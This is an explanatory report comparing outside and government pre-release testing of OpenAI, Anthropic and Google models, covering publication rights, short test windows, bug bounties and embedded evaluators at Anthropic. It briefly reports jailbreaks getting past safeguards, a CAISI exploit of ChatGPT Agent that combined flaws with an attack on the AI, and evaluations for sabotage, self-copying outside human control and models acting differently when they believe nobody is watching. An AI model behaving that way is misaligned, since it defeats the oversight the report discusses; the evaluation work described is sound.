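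Anthropic had described a good way to handle changing checkpoints a year earlier. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, outside groups testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, and Anthropic then tried to reproduce them on the early snapshots and the final version. Google could do the same when its outside testers have used an earlier version of Gemini. This would take less work than repeating every outside test, and it would show whether a problem remained after the last round of training.

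### What independent publication looks like

Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish findings from before a model's release, because a non-disclosure agreement covers them. They may publish whatever they find by testing the model after its release, but this is a small concession, because anyone can test a public model. OpenAI's system cards use excerpts or summaries of the testers' work, and OpenAI keeps final control over the text, as Google does. But OpenAI says it shows testers its summaries before release so that they can check the facts.

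For example, METR assessed whether GPT-5 could automate AI research, sabotage OpenAI's work, or copy itself and keep running outside human control. It published the full report under its own name after OpenAI reviewed the text. In its 2026 survey answers, OpenAI quotes METR as saying that the review had not led METR to change its "conclusions, takeaways or tone". Because OpenAI must approve the text, it still has power over what readers see, but readers at least have METR's own account of how OpenAI used that power.

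Government testers have published too. In November 2024 the American and British institutes released a joint report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its launch. They measured its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and found that publicly known jailbreaks got past its safeguards in most cases. They released a report on OpenAI's o1 in December. In both reports they compared the new model with older ones and warned that the findings were preliminary because they had limited time, a warning that a company summarising the same tests might well have left out.

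Neither METR nor any government seems to have produced anything equivalent for a Gemini model. The closest is the Panoplia wet-lab trial, but it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro after its release and did not assess whether Google should launch it.

The three companies' bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults but don't replace testing before release, partly reverse this pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic offer rewards for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that unlock many forbidden answers, but require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Google lets researchers decide when to disclose what they find, though it expects advance notice and may withhold the reward if a disclosure puts users in immediate danger.

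### How government testers changed OpenAI's products

The clearest case of government testing changing a rival's product came in July 2025, when CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers first thought the flaws were useless because OpenAI's other protections blocked them, but they got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack on the AI itself. They also used ChatGPT Agent to help look for weaknesses. OpenAI says it fixed the problems within one business day.

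UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards is a better example of pre-deployment testing than CAISI's work, which targeted a product already released. UK AISI started in May 2025, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and three months before it released GPT-5. Its testers attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

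UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed its software, changed how it enforced its policies, or further trained the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. Several of the flaws were in the product's set-up, which let harmful material get in or out without passing through moderation, so a tester who had used only the bare model could not have found them.

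By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an attacker before the attack was ready. OpenAI also reports that UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger than before. This account comes from OpenAI, which had a strong incentive to present the testing as a success, but it does describe what the testers did and what the company changed in response. Google has not published such an account for any outside test of Gemini.

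### Weaknesses in the rivals' testing

SecureBio had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI had agreed to five, and SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its work, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). According to the AEF-1 standard, independent evaluations often need at least 20 business days.

Google has disclosed only its longest tests, so some of its testers may have had four days as well. The public knows about SecureBio's short test because SecureBio filled in the AEF-1 disclosure, which covers evaluation conditions. A company that publishes less about its testers' conditions will have fewer embarrassing figures in the news, but that doesn't mean its testing is better.

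Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that companies often give outside evaluators only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". There are also only a few dozen evaluator organisations worldwide, by one estimate. METR didn't test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the staff. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launch models in the same month, they may be competing for the same people at Apollo.

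OpenAI also told the institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the model was in broad use inside the company, which may be too late to prevent sabotage there. It had reported the same for GPT-5. Google and Anthropic did not say whether outside tests of their 2026 models finished before such use, so either could be better or worse than OpenAI on this point. Meta reported that its outside tests came before broad internal use.

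Anthropic's government testing has gaps as well. UK AISI received an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before Anthropic released the model. That is enough time to repeat existing tests but hardly enough to design new ones. In September 2026, the British testers still had no access to Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.1, after the White House asked for American agencies to go first.

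More time and access wouldn't solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, and an OpenAI researcher has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching. These limits apply to Gemini and its rivals alike, so even OpenAI's deeper testing can't prove that a model is safe.

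### How far to trust the comparison

A long list of testers can overstate how thoroughly a model was tested. The index lists METR for GPT-5.5, although METR didn't evaluate the model directly. Google's list probably understates its outside testing. It includes no governments, but UK AISI very likely had access to Gemini 3 Pro before its release, and may have had early access to 3.1 Pro too.

OpenAI also leaves some outside testing unpublished. In its survey answer, OpenAI says CAISI and UK AISI both tested GPT-5.5 on cyber, biology and chemistry, and tested its safeguards. But when the same answer describes the tests in the published system card, it lists UK AISI only for cyber. OpenAI explains that some evaluators, including the two governments in some cases, prefer to keep their full findings private.

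Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and nobody appears to have checked it with the testers. In 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had tested a helpful-only version of Grok 4 for more than five weeks and had finished before broad internal use. By xAI's account, the test was longer than any that OpenAI or Google reported for their flagship models that year, and it gave testers access as deep as OpenAI's and deeper than Google's. But xAI did not name the testers, so nobody could check this account with them.

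The index contains at least one apparent mistake, in that Google's explanation of the late changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro also appears, word for word, as OpenAI's answer to the same question. OpenAI's own answer is missing, so the index doesn't show whether OpenAI released the version of GPT-5.5 that had been through its final evaluations. Anthropic said it had done so for its model.

The Future of Life Institute gave all three companies a C+ for risk assessment, though it says OpenAI leads in this area because of its broader evaluations and its work with a range of outside testers. A C on the institute's scale means partial assessments with "little external input". Seven experts graded each company, and the institute averaged their marks.

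The three companies could share that C+ even if their outside testing differed in quality, because the grade covers six indicators and pre-deployment external testing is only one of them. The others include the company's own dangerous-capability tests, trials with human participants and bug bounties, so a company can make up for weak outside testing by doing well on those. The experts also chose their own weights. The evidence ends in June 2026, before Astra, Argon and the arrival of embedded evaluators. The table above has blanks, but it is still a better guide to outside testing than the grade.

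### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could make testing before each launch less rushed, because they would already know the company and its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess models during and after training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his argument that such evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

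Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI was already running a pilot with METR, which was assessing risks from AI research and loss of control at regular intervals rather than for each launch.

Anthropic's first choice for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the work will include attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic admits there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

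Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools, so it appears to fail the open letter's test that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the company.

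METR comes closer to passing this test. It takes no payment from AI companies, and it joined Anthropic on 15 October with its own funding expected to cover the work. But it gets free use of AI models, rents space in a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and has some staff with close personal relationships with employees of those companies. METR disclosed these ties, which are hard to avoid in such a small field, though David Sacks, a former White House adviser, is among those who have questioned its independence.

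Six METR employees now have desks, company computers and access to internal tools at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that their access is roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, the details of the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies might leak those details. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

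METR's right to publish is the most impressive part of the arrangement. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions and can only ask for cuts in narrow categories agreed beforehand. If METR thinks the cuts go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what they were. That would embarrass a company trying to hide a bad result, and allowing it does almost no harm to an honest company.

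Ordinary outside testing is still needed alongside embedded evaluation. Six generalists can see whether Anthropic skipped a biology test or ignored its result, but they may lack the expertise to run a better one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, which has that expertise. Embedded staff may also come to sympathise with the people they sit beside. The arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could end it, although doing so after a critical report would look very bad. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes making embedded evaluators part of future AI law.

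Google's position is less definite. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Demis Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's essay within 48 hours. But Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports a matching commitment only from OpenAI. Google signed the White House accord, which promises an outside auditor or evaluator but doesn't require that they have employee-like access.

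Google has put more effort into a different idea. Rubio-Licht (2026), citing CNN, writes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Google was in talks with Anthropic and OpenAI about an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. The talks grew out of the proposal Hassabis made in July. Such a body could set the same minimum testing time and model access for every company, which evaluators embedded in a single company can't do. But it doesn't exist yet, and Google could invite evaluators in while it negotiates.

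Google wouldn't have to start from nothing. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture's deal with Anthropic isn't exclusive and that the firm plans to do similar work for other developers. A company of Google's size could easily find desks and computers for a few evaluators. Accepting METR's terms would be harder, because Google would have to give up the final say over the public version of its testers' findings.
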